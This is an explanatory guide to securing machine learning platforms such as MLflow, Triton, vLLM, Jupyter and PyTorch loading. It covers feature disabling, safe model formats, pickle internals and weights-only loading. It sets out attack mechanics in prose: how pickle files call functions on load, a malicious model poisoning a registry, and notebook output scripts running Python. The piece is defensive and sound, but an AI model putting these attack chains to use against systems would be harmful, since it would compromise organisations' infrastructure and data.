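# Securing machine learning platforms: disabling unused features, safe model formats and authentication

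## What a machine learning platform does and where it runs code

A machine learning platform is software that runs the steps of building, storing and serving machine learning models. MLflow, Kubeflow and Ray are well-known open-source examples, and the large cloud companies rent out their own. Organisations use these platforms because the work repeats. When the data changes, someone has to retrain the model, compare it with the previous version and deploy the better one, perhaps every night and for dozens of models. Automating this work is called MLOps, short for machine learning operations. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the idea to 2015 and lists Netflix, Uber and DoorDash among the companies that have fully adopted it.

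Much of a machine learning platform's work is running code that its users supply. A data scientist submits a training script and the platform executes it. An engineer uploads a model and a server loads it, which with many file formats also executes any code in the file. An attacker who gains access to these functions may not need a software bug to run malicious code. Security advice for platforms is therefore mostly about limiting who can supply code and what that code can reach. Operators switch off unused features, choose model formats that cannot execute code, require authentication, isolate workloads that must run untrusted code, and teach users that a model may be a program.

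### Basic security terms

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory, such as a trained model, into a file. Deserialization rebuilds the object from the file. Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run instructions of their choice on someone else's machine. In practice, the attacker can then do whatever the hijacked program could do, including reading its files and using its passwords.

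A container is a package of a program and the files it needs. The operating system runs the container partly isolated from the rest of the machine. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers.

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what that person or program may do. If a platform has authentication but no authorisation, anyone with a login can overwrite anyone's model.

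A CVE is a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability. CVE-2026-64849 refers to a flaw in MLflow's function for testing webhooks, the web addresses to which the platform sends notifications. The function checked the address in the request but followed redirects without checking where they led, so an outsider with no login could make the server fetch pages from inside the organisation's network and return their contents. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, is dated 17 August 2026, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 3.15.0 as the fix. Two days later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. The security firm WatchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks had begun within hours of the CVE's assignment and that the attackers were stealing cloud credentials.

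### From training data to application

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags card payments likely to be fraudulent. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, divides the life of such a model into data processing, training, testing and deployment. For security, it also helps to consider where the model is stored between those stages, and to ask at each point who supplies the input and whether processing it can run code.

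**Training data.** Most of the data comes from the bank's own payment records, perhaps with a public dataset from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Reading a table of payments does not normally run any code. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study by JFrog, which makes tools for managing and checking software packages, found one prominent exception. Until version 2.20.0, Hugging Face's Datasets library by default ran a Python script that came with the dataset. JFrog's researchers found no other library that did this and considered risky dataset libraries very rare compared with risky model formats.

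A data scientist tries out ideas in a notebook, usually JupyterLab, a web application in which the user writes blocks of code, runs them one at a time and sees the output underneath. The notebook is meant to run the user's code. The output can be a less obvious source of code, because it may contain JavaScript, the browser's scripting language. Jupyter does not separate that script from its own page, which can create and run new blocks of Python. Anyone who can get a script into the displayed output can therefore run Python on the machine that hosts the notebook.

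**The ML pipeline.** Once the approach works, an engineer turns it into an ML pipeline, a series of automated steps, defined in code, that prepare data and train, test and deploy a model. The bank's pipeline might retrain the model when new payment records arrive, then deploy it if it passes its tests. By design, anyone allowed to create or edit a pipeline can run code on the platform. Only some platforms require that code to run inside a container.

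The people who can supply that code often outnumber the platform's users. *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins, 2025) describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team carried out on clients' systems at their request. In one, the team altered a project file in the source code repository that fed the training system. A common kind of automation then fetched the file and ran it on the training machine. The team had no account on the platform itself, but permission to edit the repository was enough to run code in the training environment.

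**The model registry.** Training produces model files, which go into storage. Someone enters the good ones in a model registry, a versioned store from which people and servers fetch an organisation's models. In MLflow's registry, each new model under the same name gets the next version number, and a movable label called an alias can point to any version. The bank might give version 7 the alias "champion" and set its production systems to load whichever version has that alias. When version 8 proves better, an engineer can move the alias to it without changing the production systems.

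Pipelines and anyone else with write permission can add models to the registry. Storing a model does not run any code, which happens later, on the machine that fetches the model and deserializes it. In some designs the registry does not hold the model file. Kubeflow's *Model Registry* documentation describes a store of descriptions and file locations, from which users can deploy a model directly to KServe, an inference server. The code usually comes from pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, whose files are instructions that can call functions when loaded. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* page lists other ways a registered model can bring in code, including a folder of Python modules saved with the model and a model that is itself a Python file.

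An inference server loads a model and answers requests to it over a network, which is called model serving. Seldon Core, for example, packages a model in a container behind a standard interface, so the engineer writes a short configuration file instead of a custom web application.

The server takes input from clients and from the people who supply its models. Clients send requests, which at the bank contain the details of a payment, and these should never run code. *Secure Deployment Considerations*, NVIDIA's security guide for its Triton Inference Server, still advises operators to validate values from a request even when the caller is authenticated and authorised, because the server's code may use them in a file operation or a deserialization. The models are kept in a folder, and some of Triton's components execute code from it with the privileges of the server process. NVIDIA provides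 no security sandbox for that code. By default, Triton loads its models at start-up and ignores later changes to the folder. An operator who turns on live updates must be careful about who can write to it.

JFrog noticed a mismatch between the permissions for uploading models to be served and those for editing pipelines. People generally understand that a pipeline runs code, so editing one should require high privileges. Uploading a model looks harmless, and ordinary users are more likely to be allowed to do it, but with many model formats it also lets them run code.

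**The application.** The bank's payment system sends each payment to the inference server and receives a score, but never loads the model file. If the model were embedded in the payment system instead, the payment system would load the file itself, and any code in the file would run inside the payment system with the same access.

### Inherent and implementation vulnerabilities

JFrog sorted the weaknesses it found into two kinds. One kind, inherent vulnerabilities, follows from the formats and processes that a technology uses. JFrog's example is an imaginary library function that unpickles data from a text message. If the message is hostile, the function runs the attacker's code. By general consensus the function still does not merit a CVE, because Python's documentation warns about pickle, the function's name describes what it does, and in most cases it could not be fixed without making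 it useless. No patch will come for such vulnerabilities, and as JFrog put it, "either you know about them or you don't". JFrog placed malicious models, malicious datasets and Jupyter's treatment of scripts in this class.

An implementation vulnerability is a mistake in a particular piece of software, such as the webhook flaw in MLflow, and should receive a CVE and a patch once someone finds it. Operators can deal with these vulnerabilities by installing updates promptly. Updates don't fix inherent vulnerabilities, which require changing how people work or which functions they leave switched on.

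The two kinds are more dangerous in combination. An MLflow recipe is a settings file in YAML, a plain text format that should be safe to open no matter who wrote it. JFrog found that MLflow copied text from the recipe into its output without filtering it, so a malicious recipe could insert a script (CVE-2024-27132). This type of flaw, called cross-site scripting (XSS), has limited reach in an ordinary web page but leads to arbitrary code execution in Jupyter. JFrog concluded that every XSS flaw in a machine learning library should be treated as potential code execution.

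The boundary is also less clear than JFrog's example suggests. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, lists MLflow's loading of pickle files as a vulnerability with no fixed version, so at least one cataloguer has assigned its own identifier to something JFrog would call inherent. Vendors can also change a design. Hugging Face made its Datasets library require explicit permission before running a script. Since version 3.18.0, MLflow has had a setting that refuses models that run code, although it still allows them by default to avoid breaking existing uses. A format that looks like plain data can also be unsafe, because the software that reads it may have bugs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in model loading that each allowed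 arbitrary code execution, and argues that they undermine the common assumption that formats such as JSON are secure for sharing complete models.

### The JFrog study and its recommendations

The same JFrog study, which the company presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, provides the list of controls used to organise most of what follows. Its researchers examined six of the most popular open-source machine learning platforms to find which attacks would work against them inside an organisation's network. The work led to more than 20 CVEs across various vendors.

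JFrog also compared CVEs published over two years. MLflow had 38 of high or critical severity, while Jenkins, an older server that automates builds of ordinary software, had 11, according to the slides for Menashe's conference talk, *From MLOps to MLOops*. JFrog attributed the gap to immaturity, because the oldest open-source platforms were about five years old and AI experts are seldom security experts. That seems plausible, though the number of CVEs also depends on how many people are looking for flaws, and machine learning software was attracting a lot of attention by 2024. JFrog predicted that many more CVEs would follow in the next few years, and the webhook case of 2026 fits that prediction.

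The study ends with these recommendations, in this order:

- Check whether the platform supports ML pipelines, model serving or a model registry, and disable completely any of these that the organisation does not need.
- Run those it does need in separate Docker containers, and make sure that authentication is available and switched on.
- Treat models as code, since anyone who can upload a model to an inference server is in effect running code on that server.
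- Set a policy of working only with models that cannot execute code on loading, for example those in the safetensors format.
- Brief everyone who loads models about the dangers of untrusted models and datasets.
- Where unsafe formats remain in use, scan all models periodically or before letting them in, for example with picklescan, an open-source model scanner.
- In Jupyter, install XSSGuard, an open-source extension from JFrog that isolates the parts of the output where a script could do harm.

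JFrog sells a product that scans models for malicious code, and its published study ends with an advertisement for it. Its scanner is also one of several that Hugging Face uses on uploaded files, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason for caution where JFrog stresses the danger of malicious models or the value of scanning. However, the study lists scanning late, as a fallback for organisations that cannot avoid unsafe formats, and the scanner it names is not a JFrog product. The technical claims do not depend on JFrog, since MLflow and NVIDIA give the same warnings about their own software.

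### How one downloaded model can infect a registry

JFrog combined the separate weaknesses into a scenario that begins with one download and ends with an attacker controlling most of an organisation's machine learning systems. The scenario applies to organisations that use registries such as MLflow, Weights & Biases or ZenML. At the bank, it would go as follows.

1. **Publication.** The attacker uploads a malicious model to a public model hub and makes it look attractive enough for people to download.
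2. **First loading.** A data scientist at the bank downloads the model and loads it, which takes about three lines of Python. The attacker's code now runs on a machine inside the bank.
3. **Takeover of the registry.** From that machine the attacker gains control of the bank's model registry. It may require no authentication. If it does, the data scientist's machine probably holds a working password for it, and failing that the attacker can look for a vulnerability in the registry software.
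4. **Poisoning.** The attacker adds hidden code to all the models already in the registry, including the fraud model.
5. **Distribution.** Inference servers, pipelines and colleagues request the latest version of their models from the registry, as they do every working day.
6. **Spread.** Each machine that loads one of the altered models runs the attacker's code, and each can serve as a starting point for further infection.

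Steps 2 and 6 are dangerous for the same reason: a program loads a file that contains code. They differ in how much reason people have to trust the file. A careful data scientist might hesitate to load a stranger's upload from a public site, but hardly anyone hesitates to load the bank's own fraud model from its own registry, and when an inference server fetches the "champion" automatically, nobody is there to question it. A rule against downloading unfamiliar models therefore helps only at the start of the sequence.

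Practical evidence supports several of the steps. JFrog had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists, which is evidence for the first step and the attempt at the second. For the third, Hawkins describes finding an MLflow password in plain text in a data scientist's notebook and using it to access the MLflow server. The X-Force Red team also replaced the files of registered models on two commercial platforms, Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML, so that its own code ran when the models were deployed. On SageMaker, this required only read access to the platform and write access to the storage that held the model files, so strict permissions on the registry would not have prevented it. These attacks began with phishing or leaked credentials, and Hawkins does not describe one that began with a downloaded model and went through every step.

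## Switching off pipelines, serving and other unused features

Disabling unused features, the first of JFrog's recommendations, can protect a server when a login does not, as a flaw in MLflow shows. MLflow 3.5.0 introduced job execution, which runs long tasks in the background on the server. MLflow's optional login system did not cover the job endpoints, the server addresses that handle requests about jobs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-0545 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone who could reach the server over the network could submit, read and cancel jobs without a password. If the allowed jobs included one that could run system commands, an outsider could run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026), an entry for the same flaw in an open-source vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.1 out of 10.

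Turning on the login did not protect operators from the flaw, but turning off job execution did, even for those who had never heard of it. An access check works only if its developers covered every route to the code behind it. If no request can reach the code, no request can exploit its bugs, including undiscovered ones.

Removing a feature also helps against attackers who have a valid password. Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes attacks that use stolen credentials against three commercial platforms. A login system accepts such credentials as if the real user had entered them. Roboflow, whose inference server can run custom Python, warns customers that authentication controls who can submit the code but does not sandbox it.

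Some ways of disabling a feature are more thorough than others. NVIDIA supplies a build script that lets operators compile Triton without a given feature. More often, operators turn a feature off with a start-up setting. The code then stays on the disk, and anyone who can edit the start-up settings can turn the feature back on. If there is no such setting, operators can put a reverse proxy in front of the server, which forwards only approved requests. The feature keeps running, and anyone who can reach the server by another route can bypass the proxy.

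### What each feature allows and what is lost without it

ML pipelines let users run their code unattended on a schedule. A team that retrains its models once a year can switch pipelines off and run the training script by hand. Nightly retraining needs some kind of automation, and moving the work to a different scheduler moves the risk there too.

A model registry lets a user publish a file that other people's machines will load. Without one, a team loses version numbers and aliases and has to keep its own record of which file is in production, which is manageable for a few models that rarely change. If the team needs the registry, the operator may be able to restrict what it accepts. For example, an MLflow server can refuse new model versions whose files come from outside approved storage locations. The operator has to enable this check by supplying a pattern for those locations, and it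 covers only the file's location, not its contents.

Model serving exposes the inference server to code from anyone who can add a model, and JFrog found that adding a new model almost always takes fewer privileges than editing an existing one. The software that handles the models can also have bugs. For example, MLflow 3.8.1 fixed a flaw that allowed command injection through malicious model files. A team can do without serving if nobody requests predictions over the network, for instance because it scores all its data in a nightly batch. Without serving, applications that need live predictions would have to embed the model and load its file themselves.

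Many inference servers can also load models while they are running, so engineers can update a model without interrupting the service. Without this feature they have to restart the server. NVIDIA's *Model Management* guide describes three modes for Triton:

- In `none`, the default, Triton tries to load every model in its folder at start-up. It answers later requests to load or unload a model with an error.
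- In `explicit`, Triton starts with the models named in the start-up command and afterwards loads and unloads others on request.
- In `poll`, Triton checks the folder periodically and loads whatever has changed. NVIDIA advises against this mode in production, because Triton may read a change that is only half finished.

The default is the safest of the three, but Triton still loads everything in the folder, so a malicious model that someone plants there will run at the next restart. The folder therefore needs write protection even when run-time loading is off.

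Management and debugging interfaces let a user pause a server, change its configuration or inspect its internal state. vLLM, an open-source inference server for language models, even has a development endpoint, `/collective_rpc`, that executes arbitrary commands on the engine running the model. vLLM's *Security* guide calls it "extremely dangerous". Turning these interfaces off removes a way to diagnose problems on the live server, but engineers can often reproduce the problems on a test copy that keeps the interfaces on.

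### Settings in Triton, vLLM and MLflow

The table gives the settings in the official documentation as of December 2026. The MLflow documentation covers version 3.18.0 or later. The Triton and vLLM guides cover recent releases. Operators of older releases should check the defaults in their version, for example with `tritonserver --help`.

| Product | Feature | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
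| Triton | Loading models at run time | `--model-control-mode` | Off (`none`) |
| Triton | Requests over HTTP | `--allow-http` | On |
| Triton | Requests over gRPC, another protocol | `--allow-grpc` | On |
| Triton | Publishing performance metrics | `--allow-metrics` | On |
| vLLM | Development endpoints | `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` | Off |
| vLLM | Loading adapters at run time | `--enable-lora` and `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` | Off |
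| vLLM | Requests over gRPC | `--grpc-port` | Off |
| vLLM | Plug-ins that add endpoints | `VLLM_PLUGINS` | Off |
| MLflow | Background jobs | `MLFLOW_SERVER_ENABLE_JOB_EXECUTION` | On |
| MLflow | AI gateway | `MLFLOW_ENABLE_AI_GATEWAY` | On |
| MLflow | Loading models that run their own code | `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION` | On |
| MLflow | Custom scorers | `MLFLOW_SERVER_ENABLE_CUSTOM_SCORERS` | Off |
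| MLflow | Assistant for remote users | `MLFLOW_ENABLE_REMOTE_ASSISTANT` | Off |

vLLM's adapters are LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves. Loading one at run time requires both settings in the table, and vLLM's developers say that nobody should enable this on a server that untrusted clients can reach. MLflow's AI gateway forwards requests to outside model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A custom scorer is a Python function that a user writes to grade a model's output. MLflow stores the function's source code and executes it when the scorer runs, so anyone allowed to register scorers can effectively run their own code. The assistant is a chatbot that can run shell commands, and by default it accepts requests only from the machine the server runs on.

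The two MLflow features that most plainly run a user's code on the server are off by default. Background jobs are on by default because other functions depend on them, including automatic scoring of a live application's output. A team that uses MLflow only to record its training runs can probably turn off background jobs and the gateway without noticing a difference.

Default settings often suit one person on a laptop better than a shared server. Roboflow leaves custom Python execution on so that local users don't have to opt in. On a laptop, this exposes users only to their own code. On a server shared by a whole department, anyone who can submit a workflow can run code with the server's permissions unless the operator sets `ALLOW_CUSTOM_PYTHON_EXECUTION_IN_WORKFLOWS` to false.

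### How features have brought vulnerabilities

Some of the serious MLflow vulnerabilities that JFrog counted in 2024 let an outsider run code without logging in. More have followed, including the webhook and job execution flaws of 2026. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the project's announcements, lists more than a dozen corrections to permission checks in version 3.18.0, released on 4 November. One lets only administrators use the general endpoint for submitting jobs. The release also fixed a path traversal flaw (CVE-2026-53995), a type of bug that lets a request reach files outside the intended folder.

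Many of the fixes in 3.18.0 concern features that a small team may never use, such as shared workspaces and background jobs. The same release added online evaluation, a registry of skills for AI agents and automatic detection of recurring agent failures, each of which will need its own permission checks.

TorchServe, an inference server for PyTorch models, is a clearer case because the problem centred on one feature, a management interface that let callers register new models from a web address. In October 2023 the security firm Oligo reported that, by default, this interface accepted connections from other machines without a login and fetched models from any address. A stranger could therefore make the server load a malicious model and run its code (CVE-2023-43654). A team with a fixed set of models did not need the interface. TorchServe's developers later disabled run-time model control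 by default. They stopped maintaining the project in 2025, so servers that still run it get no more security patches.

### Why notebook output can run Python

Notebooks are hard to give up, because data scientists do much of their work in them. In Jupyter, a script in the displayed output can run Python through these steps:

1. The user runs a block of Python whose output contains HTML, the language of web pages, with some JavaScript in it.
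2. The browser displays the output as part of Jupyter's own page and runs the script.
3. Because nothing separates the script from the rest of the page, the script can operate the page much as the user can. It adds a new block, fills it with Python and runs it.
4. The page passes the Python to the notebook server, which executes it like any other block.

JFrog's researchers demonstrated the sequence with a short script, and the new block appeared in the notebook as if the user had typed it. No step involves a bug in Jupyter. The machine hosting the notebook may hold training data and passwords for other systems.

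An attacker could exploit the flaw in MLflow recipes by supplying a malicious recipe or by altering a trusted one as it travelled over an insecure network.

JFrog's XSSGuard extension sandboxes the output so that such a script cannot access the surrounding page to create or run a block. This breaks the sequence at the third step, whichever library let the script in. JFrog says the extension mitigates flaws such as the recipe flaw and a related one, CVE-2024-27133. The extension does not protect against malicious Python in an ordinary block that the user chooses to run, such as one in a notebook copied from the internet.

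An organisation that needs notebooks for research can still keep them off its production servers, and may be able to disable some of their functions. marimo's *Notebook jobs* documentation describes a function that runs saved notebooks on a schedule. The function is off by default, and while it is off, the server returns a 404 ("not found") error to requests for it.

### An example with two fixed models

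Suppose one team at the bank only serves models. It runs two on Triton, the fraud model and one that suggests credit limits, and replaces them about twice a year.

**Listing the features.** The team writes down everything that is running and what each part can do. Hawkins and Thompson pass on similar advice for Azure Machine Learning: keep an inventory of models, workspaces, pipelines, endpoints and datasets, and understand their dependencies on third parties. Attackers make such lists too, and Hawkins and Thompson's attack tool, MLOKit, can list the projects, datasets and models that a stolen password can reach. For Triton, the team lists predictions over HTTP and gRPC, health checks, metrics and run-time model loading. The team also finds an MLflow server and a JupyterLab installation on an older machine, both left over from developing the fraud model.

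**Deciding what to keep.** The payment system sends its requests over HTTP, and the bank's monitoring relies on health checks. Nobody can name a user of gRPC or the metrics. The models change so rarely that a restart at night is acceptable.

The team starts Triton with `--allow-grpc=false`, `--allow-metrics=false` and `--model-control-mode=none`. The last is already the default, but the team sets it explicitly so that a future change to the default will have no effect. The team removes old experiments from the model folder and gives the server read-only access to it. It then archives the records on the MLflow server and shuts down both programs on the older machine.

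Someone tests the result from an ordinary office computer, because a test on the server would not show what other people can reach. A sample payment should still get a score, but a request to load the fraud model should return an error. That request names a model the server already has, so that if the setting is wrong, the server at worst reloads it. The addresses for gRPC, metrics, MLflow and JupyterLab should not respond at all.

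When a tester tries a feature that should be off, a refused connection, a "404" or a message that the function is disabled suggests that it is. MLflow, for instance, has a mode in which the server handles only stored files and answers every other request with an error that includes the word "disabled". A password prompt means that the feature is still on and its safety depends on authentication (see "Requiring authentication on platform services"). The team saves the tests as a script so that it can repeat them.

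### Where switching off falls short

vLLM servers that generate text include the endpoints `/pause`, `/abort_requests` and `/update_weights` by default, and the guide lists no setting that removes them. A caller can use them to stop the service, discard requests in progress or alter the model without the server's API key, the password that protects its main functions. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy that forwards requests only to approved endpoints. This is safer than blocking known bad endpoints because the proxy will also block any that a later version adds. An engineer can test the proxy by requesting `/is_paused`, which only reports a status, rather than `/pause`, which would halt the service if the proxy let it through.

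Disabling a feature can also replace one risk with a worse one. By default, an MLflow server passes model files between users and the organisation's storage, so users don't need credentials for the storage itself. The option `--no-serve-artifacts` turns this off and makes the server simpler, but each user's machine then needs its own storage credentials. MLflow's documentation says this may not be good security practice. The X-Force Red team used write access to storage to replace model files on SageMaker. The default also has a drawback, since everyone who uses the server can reach every file it can. It is probably still the better choice for most organisations, because an administrator can protect one server more easily than credentials on dozens of laptops.

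An upgrade can undo earlier work by adding features with their own defaults. MLflow added job execution in version 3.5.0, and *MLflow 3.9.0 release* (Kawamura, 2026) announced the assistant, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. An inventory made before those versions would include neither. Settings can also become outdated. Before version 3.18.0, a cautious operator could set `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION` to false. That setting still works, but MLflow's developers now discourage its use, and it blocks only files in pickle and the related cloudpickle format. Its replacement, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`, also covers the other ways a model can bring in code. An operator who upgrades without reading the release notes keeps the narrower protection and may not realise that a wider one exists.

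Settings can also disappear for more ordinary reasons. Many are environment variables, values the operator passes to a program when it starts. If an engineer rebuilds the server from a fresh copy and forgets one, the default returns without an error message. Keeping the settings in a version-controlled file reduces this risk, and repeating the outside checks after every upgrade or rebuild catches any settings that still get lost.

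Operators can disable features only on servers they know about. A data scientist can start an MLflow server with a two-word command. By default the server accepts connections only from the same machine, but running it in a container usually requires opening it to other machines. After the project ends, the server may keep running for years with its original version and settings. An inventory based on what people remember will miss it, so the team should also scan its network for the ports that common platforms use and check its cloud accounts for machines that nobody claims.

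## How pickle files run code and how restricted loading limits them

An organisation that runs a registry or an inference server has to load model files, many of them in pickle format. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face are in this format. Pickle files consist of instructions, so they can store nearly any Python object, from a list of numbers to a complete model with custom parts.

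### Pickle as a program for a stack machine

When Python loads a pickle file, a component called the pickle machine carries out the file's instructions from first to last, without loops or branches, and returns the object they build. The machine works mostly on a stack, a pile of values where instructions add and remove items at the top. About half of the instructions only put data on the stack. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, describe two further storage areas. The metastack divides the stack into groups, and the memo stores values under numbers so that later instructions can reuse them.

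The table traces a harmless file of five instructions. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Step | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GLOBAL builtins len` | Finds Python's `len` function, which measures length, and puts it on the stack | `len` |
| 2 | `BINUNICODE "abc"` | Puts the text on the stack | `len`, `"abc"` |
| 3 | `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text as a list of arguments with one entry | `len`, `("abc",)` |
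| 4 | `REDUCE` | Takes the arguments and the function off the stack, calls the function and puts the result on the stack | `3` |
| 5 | `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top item | (empty) |

Loading this file returns the number 3. Python computes that number during loading by calling `len`, rather than reading it from the file.

The file contains only the name of `len`, not its code. In step 1 the machine looks up whatever function the file names, and in step 4 it calls that function with the arguments the file supplies. Python's standard library includes functions that run operating system commands. If the file named one of those and supplied a command in place of "abc", the same five steps would run the command with the permissions of the person or server loading the file. The lack of loops does not limit an attacker, because the function that the file calls can contain loops.

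Pickle can call functions during loading because ordinary objects need it to. A Python class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments when an object is saved. Pickle writes both into the file, and the machine that loads the file calls the function to recreate the object. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library whose `Tensor` class (an array of numbers, such as a model's weights) saves only a file name and a reference to the function that reads that file. Among real models from the 16 libraries they examined, even the simplest called two functions during loading, so a loader that refused every call would reject all of these models.

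### Why checking the loaded model is too late

Checking that the loaded object is a model of the expected type does not prevent an attack, because a pickle file can run code while it is loading. In the example, the function call happens in step 4, and the check would receive the number 3 only after step 5. A malicious file can also pass the check by calling a harmful function and then building a working model that gives sensible predictions. Or it can delay the harm by replacing one of the model's methods with a reference to the attacker's function, which then runs when somebody first uses the model.

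The control therefore has to work during loading, before the machine calls anything. Restricted loading checks each function and class named in the file against an approved list and stops if one is not on the list.

Model scanners inspect the file before it is loaded. A scanner has to predict what the pickle machine will do, and the prediction can be wrong because pickle has no official specification. Python comes with three programs that read the format, two that load files and one that only lists their instructions. Applegate and Kellas generated random pickle files, ran them through all three and found 14 discrepancies. Four of these discrepancies could let a malicious file past scanners like those Hugging Face uses. Restricted loading avoids this kind of mismatch because the same program checks and executes the instructions.

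It is easy to make mistakes when writing a restricted loader. Applegate and Kellas cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 25% of the projects examined had insecure loaders they had written themselves. Most teams are probably better off using a loader that other people maintain and test.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

The main restricted loader for models belongs to PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks. PyTorch's `torch.save` function writes files with pickle by default, and `torch.load` reads them. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, these files have been ZIP archives since version 1.6. One entry, `data.pkl`, is a pickle program that describes how the model fits together, and separate entries hold the model's numbers as raw data. The numbers make up most of the file, but an attack on the pickle machine needs only `data.pkl`.

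PyTorch's developers advise users to save a model's state dict, a table that matches the name of each set of weights to its values, instead of the whole model object. Rebuilding this table takes very few functions, and weights-only loading, which a programmer requests with `weights_only=True`, permits little else. The code change that introduced it, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, approved numbers, text, true-or-false values, lists, dictionaries and a handful of PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. The loader also never imports anything while it reads a file. It would stop the example above at step 1 because `len`, though harmless, is not on the approved list.

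The option first appeared in version 1.13 and was off by default. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has used it unless the programmer turns it off or supplies a different pickle module. The new default helps protect people who don't know about the option, who were the most at risk from a malicious file.

Some legitimate models contain classes that are not on the list, and loading them produces an error that names the missing item. The error message gives two ways to continue, both meant only for trusted files. A programmer can set `weights_only` to `False`, which will probably work but removes the protection, or approve the missing item. The approval can last for the rest of the program, with `add_safe_globals`, or only for a marked block of code, with `safe_globals`. `safe_globals` is safer because the approval does not apply to other files loaded after the block.

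Suppose a data scientist at the bank meets this error. Before approving anything, she can call `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which lists the unapproved names in the file without loading it. The list may be incomplete because some types, such as certain number types from NumPy, a library for numerical work, are created only during loading, so she may need a second attempt. PyTorch then leaves it to the user to judge whether each function is safe with any arguments the file might supply. A familiar name from a respected library is not proof of safety, because the function may open or load other files.

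PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False` for older files that contain a whole model object. Loading a file with this setting amounts to running it as a program, so the bank should use it only for files whose source it trusts, and preferably convert them to state dicts afterwards.

Operators who run code they cannot easily edit can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which forces weights-only loading on every call to `torch.load`, including calls that set `weights_only=False`. A second variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the protection off, but only for calls that do not set `weights_only`. Operators who find this second variable in a start-up script should ask why it is there. For code that a team does control, the Python security checker Bandit has a rule, *B614*, that flags unsafe uses of `torch.load`.

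None of this protects files that a program opens with a different loader. If the bank's fraud model came from a different library and an engineer saved it with plain pickle, Python's own loader would read it without checking its contents against an approved list.

### Flaws in weights-only loading

For more than two years, the standard advice was to load untrusted PyTorch files with `weights_only=True`. In April 2025, the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even with this setting. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-32434), notes that PyTorch's security documentation had treated the setting as safe. The flaw affected every version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 on the current scale and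 9.8 on the previous one.

Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a talk that Zhou and a colleague gave at Black Hat USA 2025, explains that `torch.load` also accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's computations along with its weights. A separate engine with over 2,000 built-in operations processed those files, and some of the operations could read and write files on the machine. Weights-only loading, with its approved list, restricted the pickle machine but had no effect on this engine. The researchers confirmed that they could run code through vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Both projects have since released fixes.

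A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted loader itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published on 27 January, rates it 8.8. The loader did not properly check that instructions for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary, or that the archive held as much data as the file declared. A crafted file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code without naming any unapproved function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) credits Zhou with this discovery too. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

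PyTorch's documentation now says weights-only loading does not prevent denial of service, in which a file crashes or overloads the program. It also says memory corruption may still be possible despite the developers' efforts, during loading or afterwards, when other code uses an unexpected object from the file.

| PyTorch version | Weights-only loading | Published flaws that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
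| Before 1.13 | Not available | – |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Optional | CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.6.0 to 2.9.1 | Default | CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.10.0 and later | Default | None listed at the end of August 2026 |

The last row relies on DepScope, a database of software bugs. On 31 August 2026, its list for PyTorch contained no later flaw in weights-only loading, but it did include an unfixed deserialization flaw in the code that loads pt2, another PyTorch format. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) rates that flaw only 1.9 because an attacker would already need access to the machine. Like the TorchScript case, it concerns a separate route for loading models.

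Many organisations run older versions of PyTorch than they realise. Projects that build on PyTorch often require one exact version, and Conference Intel reports that this left users exposed long after the TorchScript fixes were available. Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2026-24747* lists the Linux distribution's PyTorch packages 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable. The bank should therefore check the version inside each container and notebook environment, because the inference server may run an older version than the engineers' laptops.

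### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle file. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel together published over 500 models that were available only in pickle, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were also pickle-only.

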